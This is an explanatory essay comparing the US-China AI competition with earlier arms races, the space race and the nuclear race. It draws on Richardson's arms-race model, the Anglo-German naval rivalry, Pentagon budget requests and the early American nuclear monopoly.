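# The AI race between countries compared with earlier arms races and industrial rivalries

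## What it means to call AI a race between countries

Heads of government, company executives and scholars often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, and most of them mean the United States and China. They compare it mainly with the nuclear arms race and the space race, and sometimes with the industrial rivalries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The choice of comparison matters because a government that believes it is in an arms race spends money, keeps secrets and bargains with its rival differently from one that believes its companies are competing to sell software.

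### The official statements

The most quoted line comes from Russian president Vladimir Putin, who said of AI in an "open lesson" to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) took this wording from the Russian state-funded outlet RT. The official English text, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), covers only Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI, so the wording rests on press translations. In a rarely quoted follow-up reported by the news site GantNews, Putin added that no single "pair of hands" should get a monopoly in the field and promised that, if Russia led in AI, it would share the technology with the world as it shares nuclear technology.

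Six weeks earlier, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". China was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, ahead of them in some technologies by 2025, and "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Its core AI industry was to have sales of more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030. The council also wanted to use AI for national defence and the care of an ageing population. It acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, original basic theory, high-end chips and enough first-rate researchers.

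The American counterpart is the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), which begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three Trump advisers who signed the introduction expect the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set the world's standards and collect economic and military benefits. They say America must win this race as it won the space race. When Trump launched the plan, he said that America started the AI race and "is going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

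These claims are about rather different things. Putin was talking about mastery of the world. The State Council talked largely about technological rank and industrial output, and Trump's advisers largely about market share, though they also mentioned military benefits and a moon landing.

### The basic terms, and who makes what

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Companies train these models by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips. The processing power those chips supply is called *compute*, and both training a model and answering its millions of users take a great deal of it. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A company can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as an *open-weight model*, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Even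 without seeing the weights, a competitor can copy part of a better model's ability by training its own model on the better model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of it. Companies hope to build both. *Export controls* are laws that ban the sale of certain goods or knowledge abroad or require a license for it. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

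American companies make most of the leading AI models. Buchanan and Collins (2025) write in *The AI Grand Bargain* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lead on almost every measure of general capability. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and both have published model weights. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits.

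The competitors in the AI "race between countries" are mostly companies, at least on the American side, whereas the nuclear and space programmes ran on public money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The figures cover different years and the government figure excludes military spending, but these differences are too small to reverse a gap of more than thirty to one.

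### Three meanings of "race"

People use the word for at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "AI race" is an arms race in the proper sense, a military build-up in which rival states improve their weapons in response to each other. But people also use "arms race" far more broadly. When The Hill gathered reactions to American AI policy in the month of the Action Plan, the phrase "an AI arms race" came from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

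Another is commercial and industrial rivalry. Firms compete for customers, and governments help their own firms through subsidies, standards and trade policy. Second place can still be very profitable, and both countries can get richer at once. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory in this sense: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." (The "stack" includes chips, data centres, models and applications.) The definition is reasonable, but it describes a market share, which a country can later lose.

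The remaining meaning is a sprint to a breakthrough that settles the contest. On this view, the first country to reach AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. This is the only sense in which a country could literally win the race, and the only one in which a lead of a few months could justify almost any sacrifice.

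A person can support some of these races and dread another. Beall (2025), testifying before a committee of the US House of Representatives, wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he told the committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and he thought a treaty might be needed to keep the rivalry from ending in mutual destruction.

Confusing the meanings of "race" also leads people to misapply evidence. If Chinese open-weight models are popular in Brazil or Indonesia, that is relevant to the commercial rivalry, but it is very weak evidence about who would reach superintelligence first or whether either army is arming in response to the other.

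The space race, to which the Trump administration compares the AI race, was short and had an unusually clear target. The Soviet Union put the first human in space and the United States put the first on the moon. Both countries then retreated from human exploration for decades, according to Axios. Reaching the moon first gave the United States no control over space. The rivalry also helped bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. If AI resembles the space race, winning may matter less than the Action Plan implies.

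Axios also argues that nobody has named a target for AI as clear as reaching the moon, since no two companies or experts mean the same thing by "smarter than people". This is a good reason to distrust any announcement of victory, but a weaker one for thinking there is nothing to win, because a country could gain an overwhelming capability, in cyberattack for instance, before anyone had agreed on what to call it.

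### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre offer a finer division, which RAND, an American research institute with a long history in defence, has taken up. In Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the contests are these:

- to develop the technology itself, up to AGI;
- to put AI to military and intelligence use;
- to adopt it across the national economy;
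- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and standards;
- to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety until something goes badly wrong.

Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in developing the technology but is in a far more precarious position in the other four. Their five-part division improves on a threefold one mainly on the commercial side, by separating adoption at home from sales abroad. They say American firms excel at software, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers poorer countries subsidised systems that are "good enough". The CNAS (2025) commentary, from a Washington think tank, makes the related point that America will not win merely because OpenAI's models score higher than DeepSeek's or Kimi on tests.

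The race to the bottom differs from the others on the list because a country can do well in it only by not competing. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recasts it as managing risk, which a country can be good at. He reasons that AI brings continuing benefits but also continuing harms from accidents, misuse and disruption, and that what counts is the difference, added up over the years. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose advanced AI is worth 10 a year to any country that has it. Country A gets it first but loses 6 a year to accidents. Country B gets it two years later and loses only 3 a year. Five years after A gets it, A has gained 20 and B has gained 21, and B's lead grows every year after that.

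The arithmetic holds as long as A does nothing with its two years except collect benefits. The result would change if A could use that time to build still better AI or to stop B from getting there at all. The pentathlon comparison also assumes that no single event can end the competition, and people who see the race as a sprint reject that assumption.

### Three things nobody knows yet

Which of these pictures is right depends on unsettled facts about AI and China. The most useful guide to them is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

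AI may reach superintelligence, including systems that improve themselves. Or it may stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very strong at things like mathematics and code, weaker at judgment or physical work, and subject to limits that last a long time.

Rivals can copy an advance by stealing a model's weights, distilling the model (training another one on its outputs), or finding ways to train on older chips. But the hardware, data and experienced people behind a frontier model may be much harder to reproduce than the model itself.

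China may be paying for huge training runs in order to overtake the United States and reach the frontier first, or it may be concentrating on putting existing AI to use and counting on imitating American breakthroughs once they appear.

The advice depends heavily on the answers. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman describe the contest as something between an arms race and a space race. Washington might then have to consider a project like the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. If copying were easy instead, a single national champion would add little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The United States would still race, but defensively, and would put much more effort into protecting its networks and infrastructure and into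 defending against biological attack. If AI turns out to be bounded, with copying hard and China racing, the two countries would be in a long, hard innovation contest with lower stakes.

The three questions that define the eight worlds are linked. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how it judges the other two, and they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. So even if China is not racing now, it could start later. American policy can also change the answers, since export controls can make copying harder. A government therefore cannot simply find out which world it is in and then choose a matching strategy, because its strategy partly determines which world that is.

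### Questions for any comparison

Anyone who likens AI to an earlier race therefore owes an answer to five questions.

1. *Who competes?* The answer might be states, or companies whose interests match their government's only in part. Sullivan and Feldman note that some American laboratories would rather build their largest data centres abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. Other countries may be playing a different game altogether. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that only the United States and China are in a contest where coming first is what counts, and that everyone else can get by on AI that is good enough.

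2. *For what?* Weapons, customers, technical standards and superintelligence are different prizes, and a country may want one of them without caring much about the rest.

3. *What leaks to rivals?* Know-how can travel in people's heads, in published research, in stolen files or in the product itself. Späth observes that open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. That sits awkwardly with his claim about the United States and China, because if the pattern holds for them too, coming first is worth a few months.

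4. *What does a lead buy?* It may bring a year of higher profits, a military edge that lasts until the other side adapts, or a position from which the leader can keep others from ever catching up. The length of the lead matters less than what its holder can do before it runs out.

5. *What ends the contest?* A rival may give up or collapse, or the two sides may sign a treaty. The technology may become so common that nobody profits from being ahead in it. Or there may be no end at all, as with most competition between industries, where the firms simply go on to the next product.

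## How an arms race works, and whether military AI is one

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had driven ambulances at the front in 1914–18, reduced the arms race in its proper, military sense to two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the amounts of arms the two countries have, which Richardson measured by their military budgets, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts change. The coefficient a is how strongly the first country reacts to each unit of the second country's arms, and b is how strongly the second reacts to the first. The terms with m and n stand for fatigue, meaning that the more a country already spends, the harder its taxpayers resist spending more. Richardson called g and h grievances. They cover ambition, hostility and anything else that would make a country arm even if its rival had no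 weapons.

Two identical countries with a = b = 0.3, m = n = 0.5 and g = h = 10 will stay at 50 units of arms each once they get there, because each year reaction adds 15, grievance adds 10 and fatigue takes away 25. If both start from zero, they each reach about 43 units after ten years and 49 after twenty, and they never pass 50. If a and b are 0.6 instead, each country reacts more strongly to the other's arms. At 50 units, reaction adds 30 a year while fatigue still takes away only 25, so both keep building, and the more they have, the faster they build. Starting from zero, they each reach about 172 units after ten years and 639 after twenty.

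Richardson's condition for the build-up to settle is mn > ab, which means fatigue has to outweigh reaction. In the calm example 0.25 is greater than 0.09. In the jumpy one 0.25 is less than 0.36, and any positive grievance makes both countries build up without limit. The grievances, g and h, don't appear in the condition, so doubling them in the calm example only moves the resting point from 50 to 100. Because the condition multiplies the two reactions together, one calm country can steady a nervous one. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the two settle at about 157 and 114.

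Richardson tried the model on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increases, plotted against the total, lay almost on a straight line, as the model predicts for a runaway race. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only a handful of points and budgets that grew exponentially for purely domestic reasons could give much the same line. It is easy to find two rising budgets but much harder to show that a and b, rather than g and h, are driving the increases. Every attempt to decide whether military AI is an arms race runs into this problem.

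### The security dilemma

A country can react strongly to its neighbour's weapons without wanting to attack anybody, because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis gave the standard account of it in 1978. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, adopts that account in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

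Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If attacking is easier, even a small lead is frightening and whoever strikes first has an advantage. If the weapons look the same, a peaceful country cannot show that it is peaceful. The dilemma is worst when both are true, and it nearly disappears when defending is easier and neighbours can tell the weapons apart.

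Whether AI favours attack or defence seems to depend on where the fighting is. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 podcast interview that on land in Ukraine, drones appear to be making the front lines more static, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Drones favoured attack there, although the attacks helped the country that had been invaded. Scharre expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already relies on software and isn't slowed by supply lines.

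Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A general could use the same model to plan supply convoys or to pick targets, and a software update can change what a drone can do without changing anything an inspector could see. Some systems, though, such as interceptors that shoot down drones over an air base, are fairly clearly defensive. In the same interview, Scharre points out that countries can compare fleets of aircraft and tanks, and decide not to fight when they are badly outnumbered, but they can't compare swarming algorithms without using them against each other.

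Jervis believed that a rivalry with indistinguishable weapons could stay moderate as long as defence kept the advantage, because a state then has to match only part of what its rival builds. In Richardson's terms, a and b stay small. So if the Ukrainian front is a good guide to AI-assisted war on land, the dilemma in land warfare is real but bearable, though the front provides very little evidence about cyberattack.

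Scharre cites Charles Glaser, a political scientist, who argued that making a rival less secure can deter an aggressor, and that arming is sometimes rational even when the other side will respond. A country loses by arming when the response cancels its gain or makes war worse. Germany developed poison gas before and during the First World War partly because it feared French work on similar weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

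### What a real arms race looked like

The rivalry between the British and German navies before 1914 is the textbook case of an arms race. The German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 set out a building programme in advance. The second law provided for 38 battleships, and its preamble described a fleet so strong that fighting it would endanger the position of even the greatest naval power, which could only mean Britain.

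In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made all of them obsolete, including Britain's own large stock. Germany built dreadnoughts too, and in 1908 raised its rate to four large warships a year. The following year the British Admiralty asked for six new ships, while ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public panic over secret German building, the government ordered eight. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, as did American fears of a "missile gap" half a century later.

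British naval estimates rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to about £41 million in 1910–11 and more than £51 million in 1914–15. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, made action and reaction an explicit policy when he told Parliament that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than the existing German law provided for, and would lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to it. When war came in August 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers and Germany about 17. The race had already slowed by then because Germany was short of money and needed more of it for the army, which is an example of Richardson's fatigue.

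In the naval race, an attaché could count the ships. Each navy knew whom it was building against, and one side adjusted its budget in response to the other's within a year or so. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, says AI has no such count, which is one of his main objections to the phrase "AI arms race". He argues that battleships, missiles and bombs gave an obvious way to see who was ahead, whereas the most reliable measures of success in AI are company revenue and market share.

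### How scholars code arms races

Researchers studying whether arms races cause wars can't rely on textbook cases, so they need a rule for identifying races from budget data. The best-known rule is the one Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, which Scharre also uses. Under this rule, two or more countries must raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time. They must have roughly comparable strength and closely entangled foreign policies, and they must be raising spending because they are competing with each other, not because of domestic politics. Wallace took 4–5% a year, after inflation, as the normal growth in military spending. In an arms race, growth is above 10% and can reach 20–25%.

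The 10% threshold is crude. British naval estimates grew by about 8% a year on average between 1908–09 and 1914–15, before allowing for inflation. Even the Anglo-German naval race would therefore fall below the threshold on average, although it would pass in its year of fastest growth. Growth below 10% is weak evidence that there is no race in one class of weapon.

Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 that came after an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. Other scholars soon criticized this result because Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which inflated the number of wars, and because his index could count a build-up by only one side as an arms race. Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983, counting a mutual build-up only when both countries had raised military spending by at least 8%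 a year for three years. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no mutual build-up before them.

Scholars still disagree about how strongly arms races are linked to war. Countries arm when they expect to fight each other, so some link would exist even if the weapons did not cause any wars. Establishing whether military AI is an arms race would therefore not settle how likely war is.

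### Scharre's case against the phrase

Scharre accepts that the United States and China meet Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and entangled policies. He objects to calling their competition an arms race because of the word "arms" and the amount of money involved.

He argues that AI is an enabling technology with uses all over the economy, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank, and that the largest national advantages will probably come from civilian uses. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but he thinks that also counts against the phrase "arms race", since most of them weren't building weapons. In the interview with Rodriguez four years later, he put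 AI at roughly 1% of the defence budget. He described the US–Chinese contest as an "adoption competition", won by the military that works out how to use the technology.

Scharre still sees dangers, and the one that worries him most is competition in speed. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked what America would do if its competitors let machines make the decisions and those decisions were worse but faster. Two rival countries might each automate to keep up with the other, and neither would gain an advantage, but a war between them would become too fast for any human to follow. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading programs acting in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a battle that way. He is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do, for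 predator and prey both getting faster without either getting ahead.

Rushing can also put unsafe equipment into service. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. A belief that the country is in a race would add to such pressure, and the current American leadership openly holds that belief. Lawfare reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI.

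### Have the budgets overtaken him?

In the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, its name for the Department of Defense, the Trump administration asks for $58.5 billion for AI and for a command network that links sensors and weapons across the services. It asks for another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. If the two lines don't overlap, they make up nearly 8% of the $1,450 billion total request.

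Most of this money, though, was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The request consists of a $1,100 billion base budget, which Congress handles in the ordinary way, and $350 billion that depended on a reconciliation bill. The shares are quite different without the reconciliation money.

| US military spending | Amount | Share of the relevant total |
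|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 (Scharre) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and command network, full 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, full 2027 request | $54.0 billion | 3.7% |
| AI and command network, 2027 base budget | at most $12.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2027 base budget | at most $14.8 billion | 1.3% |

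The comparison with 2020 is rough because the 2020 figure covers research, while the new ones also include purchases and a communications network. Even so, AI's share of the base budget is about the same as the share Scharre gave in 2025.

The largest AI item is $46.0 billion for what the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls sovereign AI infrastructure, which means government-owned chips and computing centres to replace clusters that different offices had bought piecemeal. This is much more like building power stations than building battleships, so the purpose of the spending supports Scharre's comparison with electricity, even though the amount contradicts his percentage.

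Drones are a harder case for him, because the requested increase in spending would meet the growth threshold in any definition of an arms race. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era scheme to buy thousands of cheap drones mainly for the Pacific, received $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%, with only $1 billion of it in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). This appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

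But a good deal of the drone money has little to do with AI. Of the $53.6 billion that depended on reconciliation, the department wanted $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for shooting down enemy drones, $13.5 billion for supplying unmanned systems in contested areas and $4.3 billion for training and personnel. It wanted $4.5 billion, or about 8%, for software that would let the machines work together. A drone doesn't need AI if a person controls it remotely, as was still the case for most drones over Ukraine when Scharre spoke to Rodriguez.

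It is also unclear whether Congress will provide the money. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group and $1.4 billion for a task force against small drones, and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged the reconciliation bill "likely off the table". Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

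The Senate committee's own bill moved some of the requested money into the ordinary budget. It has $6.2 billion, about 0.6% of the bill, for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Nothing was final in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on a stopgap budget.

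So Scharre's figures no longer describe what the Pentagon wants, but they still fit what congressional committees have been willing to pay for. The trend, however, is away from his figures. Even the House figure of $1 billion would more than quadruple the group's 2026 budget. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reported that, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the department may give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep the drones if Congress refuses the extra money.

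Total American military spending rose 17%, from $861.9 billion in 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is 44% higher again. Both increases are far above Wallace's 10%, even after inflation, but much of the growth doesn't meet his rule's other conditions. The rule excludes growth with domestic causes and requires the growth to come from competition between the two rivals. Almost all of the 2026 rise came from one-time reconciliation money, while the ordinary budget grew by about 1%. The 2027 request includes nearly $30 billion for repairing barracks and other facilities, and Rogers said that operations in Venezuela and Iran had created a shortfall in the defence budget.

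A single surge also fits Richardson's model poorly, because in that model each round of building provokes the next. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military strength needs steady increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't produce it. It also says that the department had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

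### A race in drones inside a wider rivalry

Scharre's argument that AI is not a weapon doesn't rule out an arms race. Steel and steam turbines weren't weapons either, but general technologies used throughout the economy. Most of the steel in Britain and Germany went into other things, yet the two navies still raced to build the one class of ship that combined these technologies. The wider Anglo-German rivalry was also about trade and colonies. An arms race can therefore be a small part of a larger rivalry and take up a small share of total spending.

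Cheap attack drones are the best candidate for such a race today. They are clearly weapons, and they can be counted. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which began in December 2025, aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov, and Hegseth eventually wants millions. There is also action and reaction, because every advance in attack drones creates demand for interceptors and jammers. The Pentagon has requested counter-drone money that would extend protection to more than 250 sites.

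It is less clear whom the United States is racing against, whereas Britain in 1909 had only the German navy in mind. The Pentagon says the drone programme builds on lessons from recent wars, which points to Ukraine and the Middle East at least as much as to China. The Senate committee lists China first among America's adversaries but also names Russia, Iran and North Korea.

China's government announces a total defence budget each March but publishes no figure for AI or autonomous weapons. Outsiders have to piece together what they can from procurement notices, and the most sensitive contracts are secret. There is therefore no Chinese equivalent of the American shares in the table, and nobody can test whether military AI meets Wallace's requirement that both sides speed up together.

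China's announced military budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, when it reached about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion. That growth rate is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold, and the budget leaves out some military spending. The steady growth is some evidence against a tight cycle of action and reaction, at least in overall budgets. But the American request of April 2026 came a month after China's annual budget session, so Beijing's first chance to respond in a published total is March 2027. Even then, a response might not show in the total, because China could put a large part of a 7% rise into autonomous weapons without its budget growing any faster than before. A rise of that size adds about $17 billion a year, nearly three times what the Senate committee approved for drones and counter-drone systems.

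## The nuclear arms race compared with AI

People who call AI an arms race are usually thinking of the atomic bomb. Analysts have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy has become the dominant one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But the nuclear race lasted more than forty years and its stages had little in common, so the lessons for AI depend heavily on which years someone has in mind.

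### A race against a bomb that did not exist

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd saw that it might make a bomb possible and feared Germany would build one first. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had helped write. The Manhattan Project began in earnest in 1942. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, and at its peak it employed around 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

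The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Private American investment in AI was nearly the same share in 2024, at $109 billion. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that four companies will spend another $4–9 trillion over five years. That would be roughly 2.5–6% of American GDP a year, many times the Manhattan Project's share.

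Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In June 1942 armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. The Americans learned how little Germany had done only in late 1944, when an intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project had its own momentum. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience, and the rest kept working. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it.

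Secrecy worked against Germany but failed against the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let most people know only what their jobs required. Even so, at least two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave Moscow details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of it. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, thinks that without spies the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

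*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a lesson for AI that the philosopher Toby Ord draws from these leaks. Some people propose leaving most AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, and doing it during the leader's head start. Ord rejects this because even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and its rivals would stay close behind.

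### Four years alone with the bomb

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Those four years are the closest thing to a historical test of what a country gains from being the only one with a supreme weapon. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, officials and experts regularly look to this monopoly for lessons about superintelligence.

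| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Foreign ministers' conference in London fails |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists win a rigged election in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | Communist coup in Prague; Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test; communists win in China |

The bomb counts are year-end figures that the US government later declassified.

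James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At the London conference in September 1945, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about it and conceded nothing. Over the next three years Stalin tightened his control over Poland, Hungary, Romania and Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 he blocked the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but none of the planes he sent could carry an atomic bomb. American and British cargo planes supplied the city for eleven months, and fear of the bomb may have helped to keep Soviet fighters from shooting them down. The airlift led Stalin to give up the blockade in May 1949.

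Historians give several explanations for why the monopoly achieved so little. One is that the United States hardly had an arsenal. David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the bombs in the 1947 and 1948 stockpile was ready for use, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about thirty aircraft could drop them. In May 1949 a panel of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30–40% of Soviet industry, but no surrender, and it thought the Red Army could still overrun Western Europe.

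Holloway's explanation is that Stalin understood the bomb was useful for intimidation and concluded that he must never look intimidated. In Holloway's view, the American monopoly made the Soviet Union more careful about starting a war but also more stubborn in negotiations. It also gave Stalin a reason to hurry, and two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

The remaining explanation is that Americans didn't want to use the bomb again. Truman told his advisers in 1948 that it was for killing women and children, not a military weapon, and he kept the stockpile under civilian control. Political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces the later "taboo" on nuclear weapons partly to these years. Some officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal, but the Air Force suspended one general in 1950 for telling a reporter so.

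The nuclear monopoly may still have helped the United States. Stalin withdrew from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey, and the United States cut its forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million without losing Western Europe. Nobody can show how much of this was due to the bomb. If the monopoly failed to coerce the Soviet Union because thirteen bombs were too few, the precedent offers little reassurance about AI, because a company can run many copies of a powerful model as soon as it has one, up to the limit of its compute. If it failed because the weaker side refused to be bullied, a country with a lead in AI should expect its rivals to resist too.

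### The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It could punish violators, and no great power could veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

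In the work Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Moscow's reading was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Anyone who proposes that China accept limits on AI while the United States keeps its lead faces the same objection.

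American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb, so the 1949 test came as a shock. It started an argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its power from fusing light atoms. A committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and told his advisers to go ahead. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, compared with a lag of four years for the first atomic bomb. The Soviet test came less than two years after that of the first American version that an aircraft could have carried.

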